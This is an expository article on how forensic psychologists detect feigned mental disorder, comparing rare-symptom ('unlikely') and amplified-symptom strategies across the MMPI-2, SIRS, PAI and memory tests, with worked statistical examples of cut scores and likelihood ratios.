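# Unlikely and amplified presentations: two ways of detecting feigned symptoms, and how each fares against an informed respondent

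## What is feigning, and how is a test for it judged?

Feigning is the deliberate fabrication or gross exaggeration of symptoms, whatever the motive. Malingering is feigning for an external gain, such as an insurance payment, a lighter sentence, a prescription or a transfer from prison to hospital. Forensic psychologists, who assess people for courts and insurers, detect feigned mental disorder in two main ways. They look for answers that genuine patients almost never give, or for ordinary complaints that are too numerous or too severe. Both methods depend on the faker not knowing exactly how patients answer, because someone who knew could in principle answer the same way.

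Estimates of how many people malinger range from about 5% in clinical samples to over 50% in forensic ones, according to figures cited in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* (2026). False accusations and missed cases both do harm. Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto (2018), in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, describe the label of malingerer as a stigma that can follow a person for life. An undetected malingerer can hold up a prosecution for months or years.

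### Feigning and its motive

Richard Rogers, a psychologist at the University of North Texas, holds that tests can show feigning but not malingering. In his training slides, *Assessment of Malingering* (2011), he makes an external goal part of the definition of malingering and adds that the psychologist must evaluate that goal, not assume it. A person with factitious disorder, who feigns to take the role of a patient, may claim the same voices and sleepless nights as someone feigning to win a lawsuit against an employer, so their answer sheets can be identical. *Introduction to Malingering*, by Dempsey, Spampinato and colleagues, likewise states that there is no test for malingering. Evidence of motive has to come from records, interviews and the circumstances of the case.

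Researchers sometimes skip that step. Rogers gives the example of a 2007 study by Ardolf, Denney and Houston of 105 criminal defendants referred for neuropsychological assessment. They reasoned that every defendant had a significant motive to exaggerate because all of them faced charges. By that reasoning, an honest defendant with a brain injury already meets the first criterion for malingering. Proving that someone is feigning also doesn't establish whether they are ill, because people with real disorders exaggerate too.

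Clinical impression is a poor substitute for a test. *Malingering in the Emergency Setting* (2021) cites a meta-analysis in which forensic psychologists and detectives were no better than control evaluators at spotting deception. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, advises clinicians to strongly suspect malingering when a person shows at least two of four signs: a legal context, complaints that do not fit the objective findings, poor cooperation, and antisocial personality disorder. Rogers tried this rule on 24 malingerers and 113 inpatients, and about four in five of the people it flagged were not malingering. Malingerers made up 17.5% of the sample, so picking people at random would have been right nearly as often. In criminal cases, many honest defendants have antisocial backgrounds, as do many malingerers.

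### The tests

A validity scale is a set of test items that a psychologist scores to judge whether to trust a person's answers, not to measure a disorder. Some validity scales sit inside long clinical questionnaires, and some instruments consist of little else. The following tests come up most often in research on feigned mental disorder:

- The MMPI-2 (Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2) is a questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements about personality and mental disorder, and its validity scales include F, built from items that are rare in the general population, and Fp, built from items that are rare among psychiatric patients.
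- The MMPI-2-RF is a restructured form of it with shorter scales, so that F-r, the counterpart of F, has 32 items where F has 60.
- The MMPI-3 is the next edition, which an adult completes in 35 to 50 minutes.
- The SIRS (Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms), which Rogers and his colleagues developed and later revised as the SIRS-2, is a fully scripted interview that yields 172 ratings.
- The SIMS (Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology) is a 75-item paper questionnaire for quick screening.

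All of these rely on what people report about themselves. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* distinguishes these symptom validity tests from performance validity tests, which check whether a person is deliberately failing easy memory or reasoning tasks. The two kinds of faking overlap little. In Rogers and colleagues' study of disability claimants, only 4 of 42 probable feigners of cognitive impairment were also feigning a mental disorder.

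### What the numbers mean

In a hypothetical example, a psychologist gives a questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no items to 100 people from the general population, 100 psychiatric patients who answer honestly, and 100 people who are faking.

One item reads "Music makes my teeth feel cold." Five of the 100 patients and 30 of the 100 fakers say yes, so the item's endorsement rates are 5% and 30%. Its likelihood ratio is the fakers' rate divided by the patients' rate, 30/5 = 6, which means a faker is six times as likely as a patient to say yes. Another item reads "I sleep badly," and 80 patients and 90 fakers say yes to it. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the psychologist learns almost nothing from a single yes.

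Now count each person's yes answers. The general population averages 2, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 2. Patients average 4 and fakers 10, each with a standard deviation of 3. Psychologists often convert such raw scores into T scores, which set the general population's average at 50 and its standard deviation at 10:

T = 50 + 10 × (score − population average) / population standard deviation

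The average patient therefore has a T score of 60 and the average faker one of 90.

An effect size measures how far apart two groups' scores are. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If fakers average 10, patients average 4, and the standard deviation is 3, d is (10 − 4)/3 = 2. Hedges's g is d with a small correction for small samples. A d of 2 is very large, but some patients still score higher than some fakers.

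To classify individuals, the psychologist needs a cut score, the point at which a result counts as a sign of feigning. Suppose it is 8, which is a T score of 80. Of the 100 fakers, 80 score at or above the cut, so the sensitivity is 80%. Ten of the 100 patients do too, so the false positive rate is 10% (many papers instead report the specificity, which is 90% here). The likelihood ratio of a result at or above the cut is 80/10 = 8.

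That figure is not the probability that a particular high scorer is feigning, which also depends on how common feigning is in the setting. If 150 of 1,000 people were feigning, the cut score would flag 120 of them and 85 of the 850 honest patients, so 41% of those flagged would be honest. If half of the 1,000 were feigning, that share would fall to 11%.

With a higher cut score, a test misclassifies fewer honest patients but misses more feigners. The SIRS-2 strongly favours avoiding false positives. Rogers gives it a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 2.5%, for a likelihood ratio of 32. The false positive rate is low partly because doubtful cases, about 23% of the total, are left unclassified. When everyone must be classified, the rate rises to about 10%. Rogers is also evaluating his own instrument, and Walczyk and colleagues note reports that the original SIRS misclassifies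 more genuine patients than its manual indicates.

Classifications near a cut score are often wrong, which is a good reason to leave doubtful cases open. Rogers and colleagues looked at people who scored within five T points of a cut score on F, Fp and a related scale, Fb. Averaged over ten cut scores, about half of these classifications were wrong. A single F score is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 22 T points either way in one large clinical data set.

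### Two ways to study faking

Researchers can rarely be sure who is faking. One of the two main ways around this is a simulation study, in which they ask people to fake and compare the results with those of patients who answer under ordinary instructions. The researchers know who is faking because they gave the instructions, but they cannot reproduce the pressure on a defendant who may go to prison if the faking fails.

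McMahon, Craig and Cameron (2025), in *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior*, report a small study of this kind on pain and stress questionnaires. An intern psychologist telephoned 40 injured workers once each, and 40 uninjured volunteers four times each under different aliases. The volunteers answered honestly in two calls and faked a work injury in the other two. On a ten-item pain questionnaire, a cut score of 50 flagged 60 of the 80 faked interviews (a sensitivity of 75%) and 7 of the 40 injured workers (a false positive rate of 17.5%). Raising the cut score to 70 reduced these to 20 faked interviews (25%) and 2 injured workers (5%).

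That 5% is two people. McMahon and colleagues think both were probably feigning. They may be right, since injured workers in a compensation system have something to gain, but nothing in the study can confirm it. Researchers running a simulation study know which participants are faking because they told them to, but largely have to assume that the patients are honest.

In a known-groups study, researchers sort real cases into feigning and genuine by some independent means, then check whether the test under study classifies them the same way. Sellbom and colleagues did this in 2010 with defendants whom courts had referred for an assessment of their competency to stand trial. They used the SIRS to divide them into 27 probable malingerers and 90 probably genuine respondents. On the MMPI-2-RF, a score above T 110 on Fp-r, the successor to Fp, picked out 67% of the first group and 3% of the second.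 Respondents in this kind of study have real stakes, but the weakness is that the sorting can be wrong. A defendant who fools the SIRS is put in the genuine group, and if he also fools the questionnaire, the researchers count this as a success for the questionnaire. Known-groups studies therefore mostly show how well a test detects fakers whom existing tests already catch, and provide little evidence about skilled ones.

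Sometimes the two designs give similar results. In a 2008 study of feigned pain by Bianchini and colleagues, claimants who had scored below chance on a memory test (a sign that they knew the right answers and avoided them) had an average T score of 82 on the F scale. College students pretending to be in pain averaged 80, and pain patients averaged 53.

### Why healthy people are the wrong comparison

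A simpler simulation study would leave out the patients and compare fakers with healthy people who answer honestly. This would make the test look better. In the invented example, the healthy group averages 2, so the effect size rises from 2 to about 3. A researcher who saw only those two groups might well choose a cut score of 6, which nearly all the fakers and hardly any of the healthy people would reach. In a clinic, about 30 of every 100 honest patients would also reach it.

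Illness also raises scores, so a study without patients cannot separate the effect of faking from the effect of being ill. On the MMPI-2, the effect of illness can be large. Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, in *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (2003), pooled 65 studies of feigning on the MMPI-2 and added 11 studies of diagnosed patients. Genuine patients with schizophrenia had an average F score of T 80, and those with post-traumatic stress disorder T 87, both with a standard deviation of 23. If those scores follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, a cutoff of T 80 would misclassify about six in ten honest patients with post-traumatic stress disorder as feigning. Walczyk and colleagues cite one author who put the MMPI-2's false positive rate at between 12% and 55% of people with genuine disorders.

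A court needs a test that can tell fakers from genuine patients, because the person being examined claims to be ill and the only doubt is whether the claim is true.

### Why a scale that works is not enough

Even when a scale separates fakers from patients in a well-run study, Rogers asks for a detection strategy, which is a stated and testable reason why the two groups should answer differently. In *An overview of malingering and deception in neuropsychiatric cases*, Rogers, Bender and Hartigan sort these strategies into unlikely and amplified presentations.

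In 1996 Rogers and his colleagues gave the Personality Assessment Inventory, a shorter rival of the MMPI-2, to simulators and to patients with schizophrenia, depression or anxiety. They used discriminant analysis, a statistical procedure that finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the groups. The resulting formula classified more than 80% of people correctly on cross-validation, a check on cases outside the set that produced the weights. In a later known-groups study it classified 60% correctly. When Hawes and Boccaccini pooled the research in 2009, the formula's effect size was 1.69 in simulation studies and 0.31 in known-groups studies. NIM, a scale on the same inventory that Rogers classes under the rare-symptoms strategy, fell too, but only from 1.68 to 1.06. A comparison of two scales cannot prove a general rule. But the formula's weights came from the data without an explanation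 of why fakers should produce that pattern, so there was no way to foresee where the formula would stop working.

When a scale comes with a stated reason why it should work, researchers can check that reason in both research designs and on several tests. If fakers claim symptoms that patients seldom have, the effect should appear in interviews as well as questionnaires, with different items and different people. If one scale fails, the idea behind it may still be sound, and somebody can write better items.

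The idea behind a test can also be wrong. Psychologists once had a plausible case for treating inconsistency as a sign of faking, because a liar loses track of the story. Inconsistency works tolerably well in normal samples, but Rogers found that it does a poor job of separating feigning from genuine patients, because people who are severely impaired, confused or weak readers contradict themselves without intending to deceive.

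## What separates an unlikely presentation from an amplified one?

In an unlikely presentation, a person gives answers that genuine patients almost never give, so giving such an answer at all suggests feigning. In an amplified presentation, each complaint is common among patients, and what suggests feigning is how many complaints the person reports or how severe they claim them to be. Rogers summarizes this contrast in his training slides as presence versus magnitude.

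Of the two items invented in the previous section, a single yes to "Music makes my teeth feel cold" carries some information, but a single yes to "I sleep badly" carries almost none, so a psychologist who wants to use ordinary complaints has to add them up. Suppose a questionnaire lists 20 ordinary complaints, and honest patients have a 50% chance of saying yes to each, while fakers have an 80% chance. One yes is then only 1.6 times as likely from a faker as from an honest patient. But if the answers are independent of one another, about 2% of patients and 80% of fakers will say yes to 15 or more, a likelihood ratio of about 39. Real complaints are not independent, since a very ill patient has many of them at once, so real scales separate the groups less well than this.

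In practice, psychologists add up unlikely answers as well as amplified ones, and rarely draw a conclusion from a single unlikely answer. The two scales differ in how honest patients score on them. Rogers, Vitacco and Kurus (2010), in *Assessment of Malingering With Repeat Forensic Evaluations*, describe unlikely symptoms as typically bogus ones that genuine patients almost never report. Amplified symptoms are typically legitimate, and genuine patients report them at fairly low levels and feigners at much higher levels. An honest patient should therefore score near zero on an unlikely scale and above zero on an amplified one.

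*SIRS-2*, the product description from the test's publisher, PAR, draws a similar contrast between exaggerating the severity of symptoms and fabricating them. This contrast is between things a faker might do, and it does not match Rogers's distinction exactly. A healthy person who invents twenty ordinary complaints is fabricating all of them, yet only an amplified strategy would detect this. A patient with real depression who adds one absurd hallucination is exaggerating a real illness, but an unlikely strategy would detect it.

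Researchers described the detection strategies before grouping them as unlikely or amplified presentations. The first systematic review of the strategies appeared in 1984 and drew mostly on case studies. The SIRS of 1992 had separate scales for eight strategies, and Rogers still listed the strategies individually in 1997. He sorted them into the two categories in a 2008 handbook chapter, and Rogers and colleagues kept those categories in their later overview for the journal *Behavioral Sciences and the Law*. The terms are still in use, though sometimes loosely. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) refers to "rare, unlikely, or amplified symptoms", although in Rogers's scheme rare symptoms are one kind of unlikely presentation.

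### The ten strategies

Walczyk and colleagues list ten strategies, five in each group, and the table follows their grouping. The examples are invented and don't come from any real test.

| Group | Strategy | What suggests feigning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Rare symptoms | Symptoms that genuine patients seldom report | "The voices I hear only ever sing." |
| Unlikely | Quasi-rare symptoms | Symptoms that the general population seldom reports | "Strangers can hear what I am thinking." |
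| Unlikely | Improbable symptoms | Preposterous symptoms, more extreme than rare ones | "My reflection telephones me at night." |
| Unlikely | Symptom combinations | Common symptoms that seldom occur together | "My back aches whenever I feel that people are watching me." |
| Unlikely | Spurious patterns of psychopathology | A set of scale scores that is typical of fakers and uncommon in patients | A very high score for low mood with an ordinary score for loss of interest |
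| Amplified | Indiscriminate symptom endorsement | A very large number of symptoms | Yes to 45 of 50 unrelated complaints |
| Amplified | Symptom severity | Many symptoms at an extreme level | "Unbearable" for 20 complaints out of 30 |
| Amplified | Obvious symptoms | Many symptoms that plainly point to serious mental disorder | Yes to voices, visions and plots, no to waking too early |
| Amplified | Reported versus observed symptoms | Claims that do not match what the examiner sees | "I can't sit still," from someone who has sat calmly for an hour |
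| Amplified | Erroneous stereotypes | Popular but wrong beliefs about mental disorder | "I have schizophrenia, so I am two different people." |

Spurious patterns differ from the other unlikely strategies because the combination of answers is odd, even though no single answer is. Rogers gives an example from the Personality Assessment Inventory, in which the score for feeling persecuted is at least 15 points higher than the score for hypervigilance (constant watchfulness). Someone who really believes others are plotting against them will usually watch for trouble too. Someone faking that belief may not think to report being watchful.

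Rogers names two further potential strategies. One is to look for overly specified symptoms, such as a headache that always starts at exactly ten past four. The other is to look for close approximations, which are complaints that resemble a genuine symptom but are slightly wrong.

### Do the scores fall into two groups?

Confirmatory factor analysis can test whether the distinction between unlikely and amplified presentations matches how people answer. Researchers state in advance how many underlying dimensions they expect and which scores belong to each, then test how well that model reproduces the correlations in the data. If the distinction holds, people who score high on one unlikely scale should tend to score high on the others, and so should people who score high on one amplified scale with the other amplified scales.

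Rogers and three co-workers published a factor analysis of the SIRS in 2005, using data from its original 1992 validation and three further samples from forensic settings and prison mental health services. A model with two dimensions fitted well and held up when they tested it on different samples. They also looked for factor analyses of other feigning measures and found them only for the MMPI-2, so the statistical evidence for two groups depends heavily on one interview, the SIRS.

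In 2010 Rogers and colleagues classed four of the eight main SIRS scales as unlikely presentations and four as amplified ones. The amplified scales are blatant symptoms, subtle symptoms (which look like everyday problems), selectivity (how many symptoms the person claims) and severity. Two sets of scores show how genuine patients do on them. Rogers and colleagues interviewed 52 patients in a secure Wisconsin hospital whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity. Liu, Liu and colleagues gave a Chinese translation of the SIRS-2 to 40 psychiatric inpatients and 40 students asked to fake a mental illness, in *Detection of malingering* (2013). The table gives average scores, which are best compared across each row because the scales differ in length.

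| SIRS scale | Group (2010) | Wisconsin patients | Chinese inpatients | Students faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare symptoms | Unlikely | 0.75 | 2.38 | 10.23 |
| Symptom combinations | Unlikely | 0.77 | 4.33 | 11.73 |
| Improbable and absurd symptoms | Unlikely | 0.13 | 1.28 | 9.33 |
| Reported versus observed symptoms | Unlikely | 0.17 | 0.43 | 6.10 |
| Blatant symptoms | Amplified | 0.94 | 8.73 | 18.48 |
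| Subtle symptoms | Amplified | 4.46 | 8.05 | 13.85 |
| Selectivity of symptoms | Amplified | 4.54 | 11.03 | 18.40 |
| Severity of symptoms | Amplified | 0.87 | 3.08 | 6.80 |

The students scored roughly twice as high as the Chinese inpatients on the amplified scales and between 2.7 and 14 times as high on the unlikely scales. One would expect this pattern if patients really have the amplified symptoms and mostly lack the unlikely ones.

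The boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. The Chinese inpatients averaged over 4 on symptom combinations, which does not fit well with "almost never". The Wisconsin patients scored about as low on blatant symptoms and severity as on rare symptoms. Most of them probably hoped to be released, which gave them a reason to play down their illness. Rogers and colleagues had also excluded three patients who scored high on the M-FAST, a 25-item screening interview for feigning that shares several strategies with the SIRS. Excluding them would have lowered the averages a little further.

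The Wisconsin patients took the interview twice, about 12 days apart. Scores from the two interviews correlated at 0.79 on average for the amplified scales and at 0.38 for the unlikely ones. Patients have lasting differences in how many ordinary complaints they have, so an amplified score partly measures how ill a person is. On the unlikely scales, nearly everybody scored at or close to zero both times. Those scores varied too little to correlate strongly, and they measure very little in an honest patient.

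There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the factor analysis. First, as Liu and colleagues point out, the selectivity and severity scores come from the answers to the blatant and subtle questions. Those four scales are bound to correlate because they share answers, so the scoring creates some of the amplified group's apparent unity. Second, Vitacco, Jackson and colleagues (2008), in *Detection Strategies for Malingering With the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test*, found that a single dimension accounted for the M-FAST's items in 244 forensic patients, and again in another 210. Judging by their names, most of the M-FAST's scales belong with the unlikely strategies (unusual hallucinations, rare combinations) and one, extreme symptomatology, sounds amplified. With so few amplified items, a second dimension might not show up even if it existed. Still, the division has good support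 in the SIRS but not much outside it.

### Where do quasi-rare symptoms belong?

The largest disagreement concerns quasi-rare symptoms, the strategy behind the F scale of the MMPI-2. Walczyk and colleagues place it under unlikely presentation. In his 2011 slides, Rogers labels it "Not unlikely" and lists F and the related Fb scale among the amplified strategies. He is not entirely consistent, though, because another slide in the same set reports F and Fb together with Fp under the heading of rare or quasi-rare symptoms.

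F is hard to classify as a test for unlikely presentations because its items are rare in the general population but not necessarily among psychiatric patients. It does resemble the rare-symptoms strategy in that both count infrequent answers, and a faker who reports strange symptoms will score on both. But a patient with schizophrenia can honestly believe that strangers hear his thoughts. According to Rogers's figures, patients between the 15th and 85th percentiles score from 3 to 21 on F, and only a score above 30 indicates probable feigning. On the newer MMPI-2-RF, male psychiatric inpatients average T 76 on its version of F but only T 60 on its version of Fp, which uses items that are rare even among patients.

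F is closer to the amplified group when judged by presence versus magnitude, because patients normally give some F answers and the psychologist has to decide how many is too many. But it isn't a clean example, because an amplified strategy uses complaints that are common among patients, and F's items were never selected for that. Some are probably rare among patients too. Walczyk and colleagues report that many F and Fb items fail to separate feigned from honest answers, which suggests a mixture of good and bad items.

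Whether F counts as unlikely or amplified matters because F is one of the most heavily studied scales in this field, and moving it can change which group appears to work better. Rogers's slides give MMPI-2 effect sizes of 2.52 for F, 2.13 for Fb, 2.02 for Fp, 2.08 for a scale of erroneous stereotypes (Ds) and 1.75 for a scale that contrasts obvious with subtle symptoms. If F and Fb count as unlikely, the simple averages are 2.2 for unlikely scales and 1.9 for amplified ones. If they count as amplified, the averages become 2.0 and 2.1, and the order reverses. Neither gap is large enough to mean much. A comparison of the two strategies is safer if it leaves F and Fb out of both groups and uses Fp as the MMPI-2's example of an unlikely scale.

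Evidence on coaching has the same problem. If coached fakers score lower on F, they may have stopped giving answers that patients never give, or they may have claimed fewer of the symptoms that patients do have. The F score alone does not show which happened.

### Stereotypes and contradictions

Walczyk and colleagues class erroneous stereotypes as an amplified strategy, as does Rogers. This may seem surprising, because a stereotype is a mistake about what the disorder is like, so one might expect patients not to share it and even a single such answer to be suspicious. But scores on the Ds scale support the classification. Patients between the 15th and 85th percentiles score from 7 to 30, and Rogers puts probable feigning above 35, so patients evidently endorse many of these items. They grew up with the same popular ideas as everyone else, and a belief that is wrong about most patients can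 be true of some. Although Ds is used because fakers hold mistaken beliefs, in practice it distinguishes them from patients by how high they score.

Walczyk and colleagues classify reported versus observed symptoms as an amplified presentation, while Rogers and colleagues classify it as an unlikely one. The scores fit the unlikely classification better. At the first interview 45 of the 52 Wisconsin patients scored zero on this scale, and at the second 51 did. The Chinese inpatients averaged 0.43 and the students who were faking averaged 6.10, the widest ratio of any scale in the table. The claimed symptom may be ordinary, such as restlessness, but patients seldom behave in the interview in a way that contradicts their claim. In that respect the strategy resembles symptom combinations.

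Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a second study, between 80 honest forensic cases (0.46) and 20 suspected malingerers (5.05). That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because forensic experts had sorted the cases after interviewing the people and reading their histories, and may well have relied on the same contradictions that the scale records.

### Faked memory loss and other cognitive impairment

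Someone who fakes a poor memory or low intelligence mainly has to fail tasks convincingly, rather than describe symptoms. Walczyk and colleagues divide the strategies for detecting this into excessive impairment, where the person does worse than genuine patients, and unexpected patterns, where the person makes the wrong kind of mistakes.

The Rey Fifteen-Item Test is used to detect excessive impairment. The examiner briefly shows a card with five rows of three items, then asks the person to reproduce them. The test is easier than it sounds, because the rows are 1, 2, 3; I, II, III; three simple shapes; A, B, C; and a, b, c. Fakers who overestimate the difficulty recall too few items. Psychologists call this a floor effect, because the task is meant to be so easy that even impaired people can do it. That assumption is shaky for this test, since people with genuine impairments often do badly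 on it too.

Unexpected patterns are results that depart from how memory and ability normally work. Genuine patients get more answers wrong as questions get harder, whereas a faker may miss easy and hard questions alike. People also recognise words from a list more easily than they recall them unaided, so doing equally badly at both is unexpected.

Excessive impairment seems to correspond loosely to amplified presentation, and unexpected patterns to unlikely presentation. Failing a task that nearly all patients pass, known as a floor effect, counts as excessive impairment, but it is also rare among patients, so it resembles rare symptoms at least as much as it resembles an excess of ordinary complaints.

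The most striking form of excessive impairment is a score below chance. On a test with two choices per question, a person with no memory at all can still guess, and will get about half the answers right. The probability that a guesser gets exactly k of n questions right is

P(k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k questions out of n. With 10 questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. One has no right answers and ten have exactly one, so the probability that a guesser gets at most one right is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. Someone who scores that low has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them.

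In the larger-scale Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), the examiner shows 50 line drawings, then presents each one beside a new drawing and asks which the person has seen before. A guesser averages 25 right and has only about a 3% chance of getting 18 or fewer. The ordinary cut score is far higher, with a score of 45 or less on the second trial being grounds for suspicion. A faker who deliberately misses 15 drawings scores 35, which fails the ordinary cut but is well above chance. The below-chance rule catches only people who fake very heavily, but it relies on arithmetic alone, whereas the cut at 45 depends on knowing how well genuine patients do.

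*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* calls scores below chance the best determinant of malingering. Rogers is more cautious. He cites a dementia patient, not involved in any legal case, who got 0 out of 50 on the TOMM. A guesser would do that about once in a quadrillion attempts, so the patient must have recognised at least some of the drawings, but may have misunderstood which ones to point to. A below-chance score is therefore strong evidence that a person had the information, but weaker evidence that they intended to deceive. Pankratz developed the method in 1979 for patients with conversion disorder, who have physical symptoms, such as blindness, that have no neurological cause and that they are not deliberately faking. He and Erickson likewise wrote in 1990 that such scores indicate motivated wrong answering but not conscious intent.

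On a questionnaire about mental disorder, an item such as "I hear voices" has no right answer that a psychologist can check, and no law of probability limits how many symptoms an honest person can have. To decide whether such an answer is suspicious, the psychologist needs to know how genuine patients respond.

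## How do tests use answers that genuine patients almost never give?

Test developers give genuine patients a large pool of items and record what share say yes to each. In the rare-symptoms strategy, they keep only the items that very few patients say yes to. Rogers and colleagues reason that people who are faking are unlikely to tell very infrequent symptoms apart from common ones. Someone who has never been psychotic may know that people with schizophrenia hear voices, but not what the voices tend to be like. To that person, "The voices I hear only ever sing" may seem as believable as any other answer.

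### Building a rare-symptom scale

A developer who follows this strategy takes four steps:

1. Give the candidate items to a large group of patients who have no apparent reason to fake, and work out each item's endorsement rate.
2. Keep the items that few patients endorse. Rogers gives 5% to 10% as the typical limit, though some scales go up to 20%.
3. Count how many of these items each new respondent endorses.
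4. Set a cut score that few patients and many fakers reach, and check it on people whose answers played no part in choosing the items.

The first step needs a varied group of patients, because a symptom that is rare in depression may be common in schizophrenia. The last step's check is needed because some items will have had low rates in the first group by chance.

In an invented example, a developer ends up with ten items. Each patient has a 5% chance of saying yes to any one of them, each faker has a 40% chance, and the answers are independent of one another. The probability that a person says yes to exactly k of the ten is

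P(k) = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is 0.05 for patients and 0.40 for fakers. Among patients, 59.9% say yes to none, 31.5% to one and 7.5% to two, which leaves about 1% with three or more. Among fakers, the first three figures are 0.6%, 4.0% and 12.1%, which leaves 83%. Other cut scores give these results:

| Yes answers needed | Patients who reach the cut | Fakers who reach the cut | Likelihood ratio |
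|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 40.1% | 99.4% | 2.5 |
| 2 or more | 8.6% | 95.4% | 11 |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 83.3% | 72 |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 61.8% | 600 |

The limit in the second step makes a large difference. A cutoff of three would be reached by 7% of patients if they endorsed each item at a rate of 10% instead of 5%, and by 32% if the rate were 20%.

### How F and Fp differ

The developers of the F scale used endorsement rates from the general population. The *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual* (Ben-Porath and Tellegen, 2020) reports that the volunteers who provided the original norms were mostly visitors to the University of Minnesota Hospital, typically rural labourers and farmers with about eight years of schooling. F originally had 64 items. For the MMPI-2 of 1989, the developers dropped four with objectionable content and kept the other 60,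 although several were no longer rarely endorsed in the new national sample of 2,600 people. They also created Fb for the second part of the questionnaire, using 40 items that at most 20% of the men and 20% of the women in that sample had endorsed. They did not use psychiatric patients' answers to choose the items for either scale.

Many honest patients therefore score high on F. Rogers and colleagues cite figures in which a quarter of people in clinical samples endorsed 15 or more F items. Researchers have proposed cut scores for F ranging from 8 to 30 items. Rogers attributes this spread to how the scale was developed.

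Paul Arbisi and Yossef Ben-Porath created Fp to deal with this problem. In *An MMPI-2 Infrequent Response Scale for Use With Psychopathological Populations* (1995), they selected 27 items that both psychiatric inpatients and the national sample seldom endorsed, and suggested using Fp alongside F. A high F score with a low Fp score could come from illness or distress, while high scores on both make feigning more likely. *Characteristics of the MMPI-2 F(p) Scale as a Function of Diagnosis*, a study of 308 male inpatients, also recommends using Fp to help interpret F, because distress and illness affect Fp less. The proposed cut scores for Fp cover a much narrower range, from more than 5 items to more than 8.

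Fp also had a flaw, because four of its items came from the L (Lie) scale, which psychologists use to spot people who claim to be improbably virtuous. Patients seldom deny having ordinary faults, so such answers were rare enough for the items to qualify. But a person who gives them may be hiding problems, which is the opposite of feigning. Ben-Porath and Auke Tellegen removed the four items when they revised the scale for the MMPI-2-RF, because moderately high Fp scores sometimes came mainly from them. An earlier study, however, had found that the scale worked better with these items. The revision also dropped five other items and added three, leaving 21 in Fp-r.

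Seriously ill people rarely endorse most of those 21 items. *Evaluating Item Endorsement Rates for the MMPI-2-RF F-r and Fp-r Scales* (2017) gives rates for 438 inpatients whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity. Fourteen items had endorsement rates below 10%, six were between 10% and 20%, and one was at 23.7%. The F-r items generally had higher rates. These patients had no known incentive to exaggerate but, like the Wisconsin patients, may have played down their illness, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

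A scale of items that are rare among patients does not always detect feigning better than other scales. Ben-Porath and Tellegen cite a study in a correctional setting in which F outperformed Fp, and another in which Fb outperformed both at detecting feigned depression. A person faking depression may see no reason to claim bizarre experiences, so a psychologist would learn less from items about those experiences.

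### Improbable symptoms and symptom combinations

The improbable-symptoms strategy uses items such as "My reflection telephones me at night." It relies on feigners mistakenly believing that a mentally ill person might say anything. Genuine delusions can be very odd, but they tend to follow familiar themes, such as persecution or control by an outside force. A developer can write improbable items without first collecting endorsement rates, but still has to check them on patients, since some very disturbed people will say yes to them.

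The SIRS has a scale of improbable symptoms, as does the MCMI-III, a questionnaire that focuses on personality disorders. Many people will recognise questions about such symptoms as a trap, so the strategy probably works best on fakers with crude ideas about mental illness.

Unusual symptom combinations are harder to recognise because each symptom is ordinary on its own. Someone might read that anxious patients sleep badly and that paranoid patients feel watched, then report both. Each does occur in mental illness, but the person does not know which symptoms occur together and cannot learn this from a list of symptoms.

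Rogers looks for pairs of symptoms that correlate strongly among fakers but not at all among genuine patients. Unrelated symptoms can correlate among fakers because each faker decides how ill to appear overall. Those who want to seem very ill say yes to both symptoms, and those who want to seem mildly ill say yes to neither.

A lack of correlation does not make a pair rare, though, because two common symptoms will occur together in some patients by chance. A test can reduce this problem by asking about a connection between the symptoms, as in "My back aches whenever I feel that people are watching me." A patient who has backache and feels watched can honestly say no, because one does not bring on the other. A faker who considers only whether each symptom sounds right may say yes.

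### Patterns across whole scales

The strategy called spurious patterns of psychopathology applies the same idea to scores on whole scales rather than pairs of symptoms. One example is the gap between the persecution and hypervigilance scores on the Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI). The strategy relies on fakers not knowing how the parts of a disorder rise and fall together. To avoid the pattern deliberately, a faker would have to know which items count towards each scale, keep track of both totals while answering, and know how large a gap patients normally show.

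Rogers lists the strength of this strategy as "complexity foils coaching". He illustrates the claim with the persecution example but cites no study for it. In the same slides, he gives pooled results from Hawes and Boccaccini that offer some support. The discriminant formula for the PAI, which combines scores from across the inventory, had an effect size of 1.69 in simulation studies generally and 1.65 with coached simulators. But the effect size for NIM, a simple rare-symptom scale, fell only from 1.68 to 1.59, so complexity may not explain the formula's resistance to coaching. The formula also did so poorly in known-groups studies that this resistance is of little use.

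A 2002 study by Bagby and colleagues, which Rogers also lists, is less encouraging. It included MAL, a PAI index that counts suspicious patterns of scores. MAL's effect size was 0.48 with uncoached participants and 0.05 with coached ones, so it almost completely failed to separate coached participants from patients. The discriminant formula did slightly better with coached participants than with uncoached ones. Rogers's claim is plausible for someone who tries to work out the rule and avoid breaking it. It does not hold for someone who answers as a real patient would, because that person avoids the pattern without knowing it exists.

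### Honest people who give rare answers

A rare answer is not always a claim to have a rare symptom. Paul Meehl, who led much of the early research on the MMPI, described F in 1946 as a measure of "carelessness and misunderstanding". Walczyk and colleagues note that confusion, poor reading and a disturbed interpretation of ordinary experiences can all raise F scores. On the PAI, purely random answers produce an average NIM score of T 95, which is above two cut scores that Rogers lists for possible feigning (84 and 92).

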